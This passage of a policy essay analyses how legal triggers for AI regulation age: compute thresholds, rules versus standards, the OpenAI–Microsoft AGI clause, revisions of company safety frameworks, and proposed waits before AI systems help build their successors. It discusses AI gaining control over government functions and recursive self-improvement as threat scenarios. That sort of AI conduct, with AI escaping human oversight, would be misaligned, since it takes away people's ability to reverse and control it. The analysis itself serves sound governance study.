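An agency could test whether capability or exposure matters more. Suppose it has 40 offices that handle similar claims. Ten could let an older model decide 20% of claims, and another ten could let the same model decide 80%. The other 20 offices could split the same way, using a newer, more capable model. Officials in every office could overturn the model's decisions.

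Officials may let the model's answer stand because they agree with it, so the agency would also need to know what they would have decided on their own. A separate team could decide a random sample of the same claims without seeing the model's answers. Two human teams would also disagree on some claims, so the agency would have to measure how often they do and look for disagreement above that rate. If the move from 20% to 80% changed many more outcomes than the newer model did, exposure would be the better trigger for that kind of work.

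Changing outcomes doesn't by itself amount to control over governance, since officials might still be able to reverse them. To test this, each office could switch its system off for two weeks and record how many claims its staff still decided. The agency would have to repeat the test every year, because staff lose skills gradually. It would also need extra staff during the test so that claimants didn't go without money.

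Researchers have yet to measure how repeated conversations with a model affect public opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend studying whether such conversations sustain or compound the change in people's views. If the effect still faded after a tenth conversation, a persuasive model would need constant contact with voters, and reach would be the more useful measure. If the effect accumulated, a small difference in persuasiveness could produce a large difference in opinion over a year, which would strengthen the case for testing capability. Researchers would also need to know what the conversations replaced, since an hour with a slanted chatbot may do little harm to someone who would otherwise have spent it reading an equally slanted newspaper.

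None of these methods would work for a model that its developer uses only internally. A regulator could test the model's abilities, but would need the company's usage logs to find out whether the model had worked on anything the company sent to a government.

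## Whether numbers or words hold their meaning longer

Once a legislature has chosen a trigger, it can write it as a number, such as 10^25 operations, or as a description, such as "the most advanced models". Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an influential economic analysis, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. For a rule, the legislature or an agency does that work in advance, while for a standard, much of it waits until a court or official applies the law to something that has already happened. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write, and a standard takes more work to apply, both for judges and for everyone who has to predict what they will decide.

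Whether a rule or a standard is the better choice depends heavily on how often the law will apply. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs €2 million to write and €1,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs €200,000 to write and €10,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 200 cases. If technology changes so fast that the agency has to rewrite the rule every two years, the writing costs €10 million over ten years and the break-even point rises to about 1,090 cases, so rapid change favours standards.

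Kaplow's analysis favours standards for some limits on AI and rules for others, depending on how often each limit is applied. A limit on the leading developers might apply to ten companies and produce a few dozen decisions in a decade, so a standard would probably be cheaper than a rule. A limit on how benefits offices automate their casework could apply to thousands of decisions a week, so those offices need a rule, even if somebody has to rewrite it often.

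The calculation also assumes that the agency rewrites the rule. If it doesn't, it saves the €2 million, but the people the rule should have protected are harmed. Standards can become dated too. Kaplow points out that once a court has applied a standard, its decision can guide later cases much as a rule would. A court that first interpreted "meaningful human control" in a case about a simple scoring program might set a test that suits few other kinds of system.

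Kaplow warns against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard, because a rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed a complicated rule, a capability score that combines four weighted benchmarks. But each added detail may go out of date, and their score would need revision if any one of its benchmarks failed.

When the law limits political power, discretion matters as well as cost. A standard gives discretion to whoever applies it, who may be the minister whose department relies on the system. A minister can easily persuade himself that his staff retain "adequate" control, but a requirement that they process claims without the system for two weeks a year is harder to argue with.

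### Leaving the technology out of the text

Some lawyers try to keep laws from ageing by describing conduct and effects without mentioning any particular technology. Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch law professor, found in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) that people who recommend this may want to treat online and offline conduct alike, avoid favouring one technology over another, or avoid frequent amendments. He supported wording abstract enough to last, provided people could still tell what it required of them.

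Chris Reed, a British law professor, distinguished three kinds of technology neutrality in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007). A law can apply in the same way whatever technology somebody uses, as the law of murder does. It can name a technology but treat every way of building it alike. Or it can suit one design today while leaving makers of other designs free to adapt. A training-compute threshold is not neutral in the second sense, because it treats a model that gets its ability from long training more strictly than an equally able model that does most of its computing at run time.

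Paul Ohm, an American law professor, made the opposite case in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). A neutral surveillance law gives the police new powers without a vote whenever somebody invents a new way to communicate. A law that names a technology becomes less useful as people abandon the technology, so the government has to go back to the legislature and explain what it wants.

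In 1986 Congress wrote a law for telephone lines that governed recording the numbers a person calls. The Patriot Act of 2001 broadened it to "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which let investigators use the same procedure for email and internet traffic without showing probable cause, as a search warrant requires. Internet use reveals far more about a person than a list of phone calls does, and as new services appeared, the same words covered still more of people's lives.

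Ohm's argument is about laws that grant powers, while much of the appeal of technology-neutral wording comes from laws that impose prohibitions and duties. A limit on AI power over government needs both a prohibition and a permission. The prohibition should be broad, so that a person who seizes a ministry with unforeseen software still breaks the law. The permission for a ministry to delegate decisions should be narrow, naming the function and the kind of system, so that a far more capable successor needs fresh approval. "Any lawful purpose", the phrase in dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, is a neutral permission and has the fault Ohm describes, since it would cover that successor without fresh approval.

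Narrow permissions might force a benefits office to keep an old system while it waits for parliament to approve a new one that makes half as many mistakes. A busy parliament might also approve everything in one broad clause, and the permissions would no longer be narrow.

### The contract that depended on "AGI"

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tested both words and numbers over seven years. Its limit on what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI).

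OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. Its contract with Microsoft, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when a system met the definition. Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system.

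The 2019 definition is a standard that is difficult to apply. Somebody would have to decide what counts as valuable work, how much of it is "most", and whether a system that does a task well under supervision has outperformed a person. OpenAI had a strong interest in the answer because a finding that it had reached AGI would free its best technology from Microsoft.

The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a report by The Information that a later agreement also required the systems to generate maximum returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. The passage quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) refers to systems with the "ability to generate" those profits, which would leave some room to argue about whether a system had that ability.

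An accountant can check profits more easily than anyone can compare a machine with most of the workforce, but profit doesn't measure what a system can do. A system that could do every job would fail the test if OpenAI gave it away, and a fairly ordinary system might pass if enough people paid for it. The profit test protected Microsoft's licence, which OpenAI could not end until its systems could pay the early investors in full. OpenAI was losing money at the time and, according to The Decoder, didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

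OpenAI lost the final decision in October 2025, when the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). A declaration would also have less effect, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Verification would still end the revenue-sharing payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights and, if it came before the end of 2030, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use.

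The October agreement also included compute thresholds, which would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before AGI was declared. Microsoft described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, but gave no figures. If they were fixed ceilings, they would restrict Microsoft very little at first and much more as ordinary training runs grew.

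The companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and the process remained the same, but two months later they agreed to new terms. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032 but lose its exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison, a software developer, inferred that the clause no longer applied.

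| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who judged it | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Whether Microsoft's licence covered a system |
| 2023, as reported | The same, plus the ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | No judge reported | Microsoft's access to the technology |
| October 2025 | Not published in the announcement | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, payments and access to research |
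| April 2026 | None announced | Nobody | Nothing announced |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed the change in September, when the company launched Astra. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes him as saying that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and that he personally thought "we're there". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft could have lost its rights to the new system if OpenAI's board had found that OpenAI had reached AGI. By September 2026, Brockman could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without affecting either company's rights.

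The charter's definition had not changed in all that time. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI published many scores for Astra but left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and the one closest to the charter's wording. A high score wouldn't have proved that Astra was AGI, because GDPval tests single tasks, not whole jobs. Altman had said on a podcast days earlier that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" at best, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

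The two companies tolerated a vague word while AGI seemed remote, then removed its contractual consequences 129 days before Brockman welcomed AGI's arrival. The timing doesn't prove that they did so because AGI was near. They also wanted predictable payments, and OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud providers. Both made concessions. The public had no part in the negotiation, though OpenAI's charter promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity.

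### Promises that a company can rewrite alone

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework without anyone else's consent, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI needed each other's. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Its critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that still scored above "medium" in any tracked category after safeguards.

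OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. The company said the framework should focus on severe harms that are measurable and either immediate or irreversible. It planned to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

This largely shifted restraint from OpenAI to its customers, because the persuasion category could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model, whereas the campaigning restrictions mainly bind customers. Most of the shift in opinion in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments had faded by the follow-up survey, five to ten months after the conversations, which gives some support for treating persuasion as reversible. But an election result stands even if voters change their minds again afterwards.

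Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The new policy requires it to publish risk reports and plans for improving safety.

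A "significant lead" is a relative threshold expressed in words. When several companies are close together, none has such a lead, so none would have to pause on that basis. Yet companies also have the most reason to skimp on safety when the race is close. Anthropic's reasoning fits Amodei's call seven months later for the whole industry to slow down together. It also suggests that a promise to pause can survive competition only if it binds competitors too.

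More precise wording wouldn't have protected either promise. A persuasion threshold of exactly 10 points on an opinion scale would also have disappeared when OpenAI removed the persuasion category. But a promise can still affect what a company does while it is in force. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, which was still in its framework.

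### How a credit score became a decision

A change in the meaning of a legal text can also strengthen a limit. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if that decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Much of its wording comes from a 1995 directive. Read narrowly, the article has an obvious gap, since an organisation can have a person approve whatever the computer recommends.

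The EU Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score, it explained in broad terms how it calculated scores but kept the details secret, and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed no explanation of the refusal because it would not have made a decision, and the bank couldn't have given a proper one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

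The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores benefit claimants for a ministry. The Polish job centre clerks almost never changed the software's profile, and a court might well conclude that they drew strongly on it. A clerk's signature would then no longer be enough to keep the system outside Article 22. But the judgment gives no percentage, so a ministry whose officials overturn one score in ten can't be sure whether Article 22 applies. Article 22 also lets governments authorise automated decisions by law if they provide safeguards, so the judgment doesn't stop a parliament from handing a whole function to automated systems.

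The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with rules that allow more automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and keep the tighter restrictions mainly for sensitive data. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the EU version so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal kept the word "decision", so the SCHUFA interpretation could survive, but more automated decisions would be lawful.

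### Two meanings of "frontier"

Definitions of "frontier" AI mix numbers and words. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, found no agreed definition. Some texts, such as the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, compare a model with the most advanced ones. Others cover highly capable models that could endanger public safety. Governments often define the term by training compute. Some critics regard the term as hype that distracts from harms AI already causes.

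These definitions can classify the same model differently. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers use to build many products. Their examples, current as of March 2025, included Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

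A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply six by the number of parameters in a model and the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it trained on. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained the model it is built on with about 18 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 6.3 × 10^24. Both estimates leave out some later training, but it would have to be enormous for either model to reach the threshold. Two of the eight models that California's advisers called frontier models in June were therefore almost certainly not frontier models under the law the state passed in September.

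The advisers' definition compares a model with the best models, so what counts as frontier changes as models improve. By late 2026 newer models had far surpassed QwQ-32B, so it would no longer count as frontier under this definition either, even if an agency still relied on it. Ravindran and colleagues describe this kind of frontier as "a moving capability boundary". It suits a law about who is ahead in AI development, but works no better than the fixed figure in a law about who controls an agency.

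The EU's AI Act combines a number with a standard written in words. The standard is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet it unless the developer shows otherwise. For a model below that threshold, the Commission has to show that the standard is met. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models fall below the threshold, and the Commission has to prove its case more often. It can still act on those models, which it could not do if the law used only the number.

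### Who gains when the meaning moves

Technical change helps developers whose models become more capable but fall below a fixed threshold, and it hurts small companies whose harmless models cross it. Nobody has to lobby for either result, and no document records it. Words such as "an official takes the decision" can also lose their force unnoticed, without any court reconsidering them.

Redrafting helps whoever can change the text. OpenAI and Anthropic gained room to continue development, and Microsoft and OpenAI replaced an uncertain event in their contract with fixed dates. Legislators can also redraft by changing a few words, as the sponsors of the superintelligence ban did when they dropped "undermining" from their definition. A regulator can keep a percentage the same but change the counting method, as American regulators did with television audiences. Outsiders can usually spot redrafting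 by comparing versions if the text is public, but Microsoft and OpenAI kept most of their contract private for years.

How a standard is reinterpreted depends on who brings a case and who hears it. SCHUFA lost because the court worried that nobody would have to answer the person affected. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court in Washington also chose a broad reading, this time of "any person", but that reading increased the government's power over a supplier. A standard therefore protects citizens well only if they can get to court and the judges are independent of the government.

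A number may hold its meaning longest when it measures the institution instead of the technology. A 30-day limit for replacing a supplier would have meant the same thing in 2019 as in 2026, while the meaning of a threshold of 10^25 operations changed considerably between those years. A ministry could still exploit the word "replace", for instance by counting a system that handles only the easy cases as a replacement. The law would need to require the replacement to handle the same mix of cases as the original, and require an auditor outside the ministry to check that it does.

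## Who may change a limit, and how earlier limits fared

Even a limit that measures the right thing will probably need changing, so the legislature has to decide who may change it. It can give the power to an agency, order regular reviews, keep every change for itself, or write a formula that adjusts the limit automatically. Governments have tried all of these methods on computers, banks, broadcasters or missile defences. Anyone who can update a limit can usually weaken it too, as happened in several of these cases.

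### Letting the executive move the threshold

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to keep the training-compute threshold current. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, the Commission "shall adopt" acts amending the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The wording leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary. Once the Commission adopts an amendment, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three.

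In the July text, the threshold was still 10^25 operations, as it had been when the Act became law in 2024. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The EU amended other parts of the Act that summer but did not change the systemic-risk rules, as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) noted in September.

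The delay may have an ordinary explanation. Enforcement of these rules began in August 2026, and companies that had prepared for one threshold would have objected to a different one. Keeping the existing figure also spares everyone from having to defend a new one that would leave some parties worse off.

EU governments can sue the Commission for failing to act, and Sweden has won such a case. A law on pesticides and disinfectants had required the Commission to define which chemicals disrupt hormones by December 2013. The Commission missed the date, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that it had broken the law. The criteria still didn't appear until 2017. A similar case over the AI threshold would be harder to win, because Article 51 sets no deadline.

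Other drafters, including the sponsors of the American bill to ban superintelligence, have borrowed the EU's figure. Hot Air, an opinion site hostile to Anthropic, claims that a draft law the company circulated in Congress also uses it, and that today's leading models take about 100 times as much computation to train. If that is right, American law could adopt a figure that the EU has not revised and that is already out of date.

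American controls on computer exports had the opposite problem, because presidents kept revising them. From the 1990s the government measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to sell machines above a set speed to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. The table shows the threshold for military buyers in those countries.

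| Announced or in force | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 95-fold in six years, doubling about every 11 months. The main reason was always that faster computers had become, or soon would become, too common to control. For the 1996 rules, officials relied on a Stanford University study, which predicted that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available worldwide by 1997. In 1999 ordinary desktop computers were reaching the old limit, and Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 with a picture of tanks, boasting that the government classed it as a weapon. The later increases came as processors got faster and servers combined more of them.

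The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly criticised these decisions. In 1998 it found that the Stanford study had little evidence for its central claim, and that officials hadn't properly assessed what foreign armed forces could do with faster machines. In December 2000 it called the whole system ineffective, because a buyer could match a controlled computer by linking many uncontrolled ones. In 2002 it objected that the latest increase would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build themselves.

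These thresholds kept up with the market, but they no longer corresponded to a fixed level of danger. A computer that could help design a missile in 1996 could still do so in 2002, when anyone could buy it. That may have been unavoidable, since a licence rule can't keep a country from getting something that is on sale everywhere. Congress did oversee the increases. It required the president to justify each one and then wait 180 days, a period it later cut to 60. The wait delayed the increases but didn't prevent any of them.

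The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed in 2006. Its more recent controls on AI chips show that an agency can also tighten a limit. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of communication with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which computed as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A year later the department dropped the communication test, which brought the A800 under the restrictions. A legislature would probably have taken longer, but Nvidia was still able to sell the chip for most of that year.

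### Reviews that only recommend, and figures only a legislature can change

California's SB 53 leaves revisions to the legislature, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Lawmakers can ignore the advice. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state agency change the compute threshold itself.

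An annual report makes it harder for lawmakers to overlook an obsolete number, but this review has two weaknesses. The list of definitions leaves out "catastrophic risk", so the department has no duty to ask whether a bloodless takeover should count as a catastrophe. The department must also consider whether developers could tell, before they train or release a model, that a definition would cover them. This requirement favours training compute over any measure of dependence, which nobody can know until a model is in use.

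A fixed figure that nobody reviews may stay in place until someone with a strong interest asks for a change. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Banks just above that size complained that they posed little danger to the financial system. In 2018 Congress raised the figure to $250 billion, though it let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for particular banks above $100 billion. The rise in consumer prices since 2010, about 15%, would have justified a figure of about $58 billion, and the rest of the increase was a decision to supervise fewer banks strictly.

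The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015. His bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and collapsed the following March. The Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that looser standards after the 2018 law had made the Fed's supervision less effective. No one can know whether the old rules would have saved the bank. The case does show that when a legislature reopens a threshold, the firms just above it are more likely to take part than the public, because they have far more reason to.

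### Caps on a share of the audience

A cap written as a percentage doesn't need a new number each time the industry grows. American law has long limited the share of the country's households that one company's television stations may reach. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission tried to raise this cap from 35% to 45%. Many members of Congress objected, and in January 2004 Congress set it at 39%. Viacom and News Corporation were already over 35%, and the new cap was just high enough for them to keep all their stations.

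The way regulators count households has mattered as much as the percentage. In 1985 they began counting only half the homes in the area of a station that broadcast on ultra-high frequencies (UHF), because analogue UHF signals were weaker than those of other stations. A company that owned only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of households and still report 39%. That reason disappeared when American television went digital in 2009, since UHF is at least as good for digital signals. The commission abolished the discount in 2016 and restored it in 2017, after a change of president. The permitted reach of a UHF-only company therefore went from 78% to 39% and back, although the 39% limit in the statute did not change.

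A cap on AI suppliers would be just as easy to manipulate. If no company could handle more than a third of a ministry's decisions, the ministry might count any decision an official had glanced at as only half automated, which would let the supplier handle two-thirds. A law would need to set the counting method along with the percentage, or let someone independent of the supplier and the ministry set it.

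A German cap is closer in purpose to a limit on AI power over government, because it tries to prevent "dominant power over opinion". An agreement between the German states presumes that a company has such power once its channels account for 30% of television viewing over a year. The presumption can also apply at 25% if the company is dominant in a related market, or if its television and other media together give it as much influence as a 30% audience would. A company with dominant power can't buy more channels or get new licences until it reduces its influence, for example by giving airtime to independent producers.

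In January 2006 the commission that applies the rule opposed a merger between the newspaper publisher Axel Springer and the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. The broadcaster had only about 22% of the audience, but the commission converted Springer's newspapers, including the tabloid *Bild*, into an equivalent share of television viewing and reached a total above 40%. Springer gave up the bid. In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court upheld a ruling that the refusal had been unlawful, but this came too late to affect the merger.

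The German case shows how hard it is to add different kinds of influence together. Somebody has to decide how many newspaper readers equal one television viewer, and courts may reject the answer. An AI company that advises ministers and runs a popular chatbot would raise the same question. A share can also matter less if the activity it measures declines. As Germans move from television to the internet, a 30% share of viewing gives a company less influence each year, and a company could shape opinion heavily without owning a channel.

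### Scoring banks against each other

Banking regulators use a relative score to find banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, compares large banks by size, links to other financial firms, how hard their services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. Each category counts for a fifth of the score. For each measure, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample and multiplies by 10,000.

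Suppose a bank has €2 trillion of the sample's €100 trillion in total exposures. Its score for size is 2 ÷ 100 × 10,000, or 200. If it scores 180, 260, 140 and 220 in the other four categories, its overall score is the average of all five, which is also 200. Any bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list. A score between 130 and 229 falls in the lowest band, which requires extra capital equal to 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets. Higher bands require more.

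If every bank doubles on every measure, this bank's score stays at 200, so regulators don't have to update the threshold for inflation or growth. But if the totals for the sample grow by 60% while the bank doesn't change, its score falls to 125 and it leaves the list, even though it is as large and as hard to replace as before. A relative score also can't show that the whole industry has become more dangerous.

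Several studies by central bank economists found that some banks lowered their scores by cutting back certain activities at the end of the year, when regulators measure them, and expanding them again afterwards. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. An AI supplier could similarly lower its count by pausing some of its automated casework during the month when auditors count decisions.

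The banking formula would suit AI suppliers better than a score based on models alone, because it includes how hard a firm would be to replace. A regulator could score each supplier by its share of government casework, of ministries served and of systems with no ready substitute. The ranking would show which suppliers had the most control. But because the scores are shares, they would not show how much the government relied on AI overall. Ten equally large suppliers would get the same scores whether they made every ministry's decisions or only checked its spelling. The regulator would therefore also need a fixed measure, such as the number of days each ministry could work without its supplier.

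### A clause for technology that nobody has invented

Drafters sometimes try to cover inventions they can't yet describe. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their defences against nuclear missiles very small, because each worried that a good defence would let the other attack without fear of retaliation. The treaty defined an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. It also banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

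The negotiators knew that lasers or another new technology might one day replace interceptor missiles. In a statement attached to the treaty, they agreed that if systems based on "other physical principles" appeared, the two countries would discuss specific limits on them. For 13 years American governments read the treaty as a ban on developing and testing such systems in space.

President Reagan wanted a missile defence that might use lasers in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser said on television that the treaty allowed testing and developing systems based on new principles, and restricted only their deployment. The administration's lawyers argued that the treaty's bans applied only to the three components listed in the definition, and that the attached statement would have been pointless if the bans already covered everything else. Their opponents replied that the word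 "currently" in the definition showed that those components were only examples, and that the Senate had approved the treaty on the stricter reading.

Within days the administration promised to follow the stricter reading in practice, while insisting that it was entitled to the looser one. Senator Sam Nunn studied the records of the negotiations and the Senate debate, and rejected the looser reading in 1987. Congress then refused to fund tests that the stricter reading would forbid. President Clinton's administration formally returned to the stricter reading in 1993. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

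The clause worked better than this history might suggest. Neither side deployed a space-based defence while the treaty was in force, although cost and technical difficulty were probably bigger reasons for that. Its weakness was that it called for talks about new systems without stating plainly what the parties could do in the meantime. A law on AI could avoid this by prohibiting new methods until the legislature approves them. For example, it could provide that no system may decide asylum appeals by any method the legislature has not approved. The treaty was also defended by Congress, which controlled the money. Without that control, the president's lawyers would have made the final decision about a limit that bound the president.

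### Laws with an expiry date, and duties that wait for a tool

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Patriot Act of 2001, which expanded American surveillance, set 16 of its provisions to expire in December 2005. After short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two, along with a related power from 2004. The government used one of these powers to collect the phone records of most Americans in bulk. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, Congress let that power lapse for a day and then replaced it with a law that ended bulk collection. The remaining powers expired in March 2020 because Congress couldn't agree on another extension.

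Renewal had usually been a formality, but the expiry date gave opponents their chance once the public knew what was going on. A sunset clause favours those content for the law to lapse. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, expired ten years later because its supporters couldn't get a new law through Congress. Expiry dates therefore suit permissions better than prohibitions. If a ministry's authority to automate benefit decisions ends after three years, the ministry has to explain why it should get it back, whereas it can simply wait for a three-year limit on that authority to expire.

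The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, has proposed a trigger that works the other way round. A legislature could pass duties that would be too expensive to impose today and delay their start until AI tools can automate compliance well enough to make them cheap. Suppose a law requires ministries to keep a full, searchable record of how an AI system reached each of its rulings, starting when an approved tool can produce the record for less than €1 a ruling. At two million rulings a year, the records would cost less than €2 million a year when the duty began.

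Unusually, improvements in AI make this limit stricter. It also answers the complaint that early rules burden small companies. But it depends on whoever certifies the tools. A developer that disliked the duty could keep its best tool off the market or argue that every rival's was unreliable. And if the same company makes both the tool that writes the record and the system that makes the rulings, the ministry must rely on that company's software for information about the company's own system.

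### Slowing AI down instead

All these methods are meant to make the law keep up with the technology. The alternative is to slow the technology so that the existing methods have time to work.

Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known case for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had seen little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to advance much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The July attack on Hugging Face had also persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He now thought an extra "year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies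 spent it on safety. He also wanted to give the public time to deliberate.

The September essay proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian ones. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a possible system of checkpoints, in which a developer whose model reached a defined capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing the model further or releasing it.

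At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

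Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Hot Air's summary adds that an agency could lengthen the wait substantially and would probably make narrow exceptions for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

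Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost absurdly short. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a dangerous level. On that assumption, Anthropic's experiment would add 84 days in total, and the proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540, about the lower half of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Both totals are upper limits, because the developer's older models could continue the research during each wait. Anthropic's voluntary step is therefore of little use as a delay, but it may be more useful as a test of whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research and whether outsiders can check that it has.

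A waiting period has an advantage over most limits, because 60 days gives human evaluators the same working time however capable the model is. They may have more to check as models improve, which is the best reason for letting an agency extend the period. The trigger for the wait is less secure, because a developer might release five small improvements, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last, and never have to wait. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

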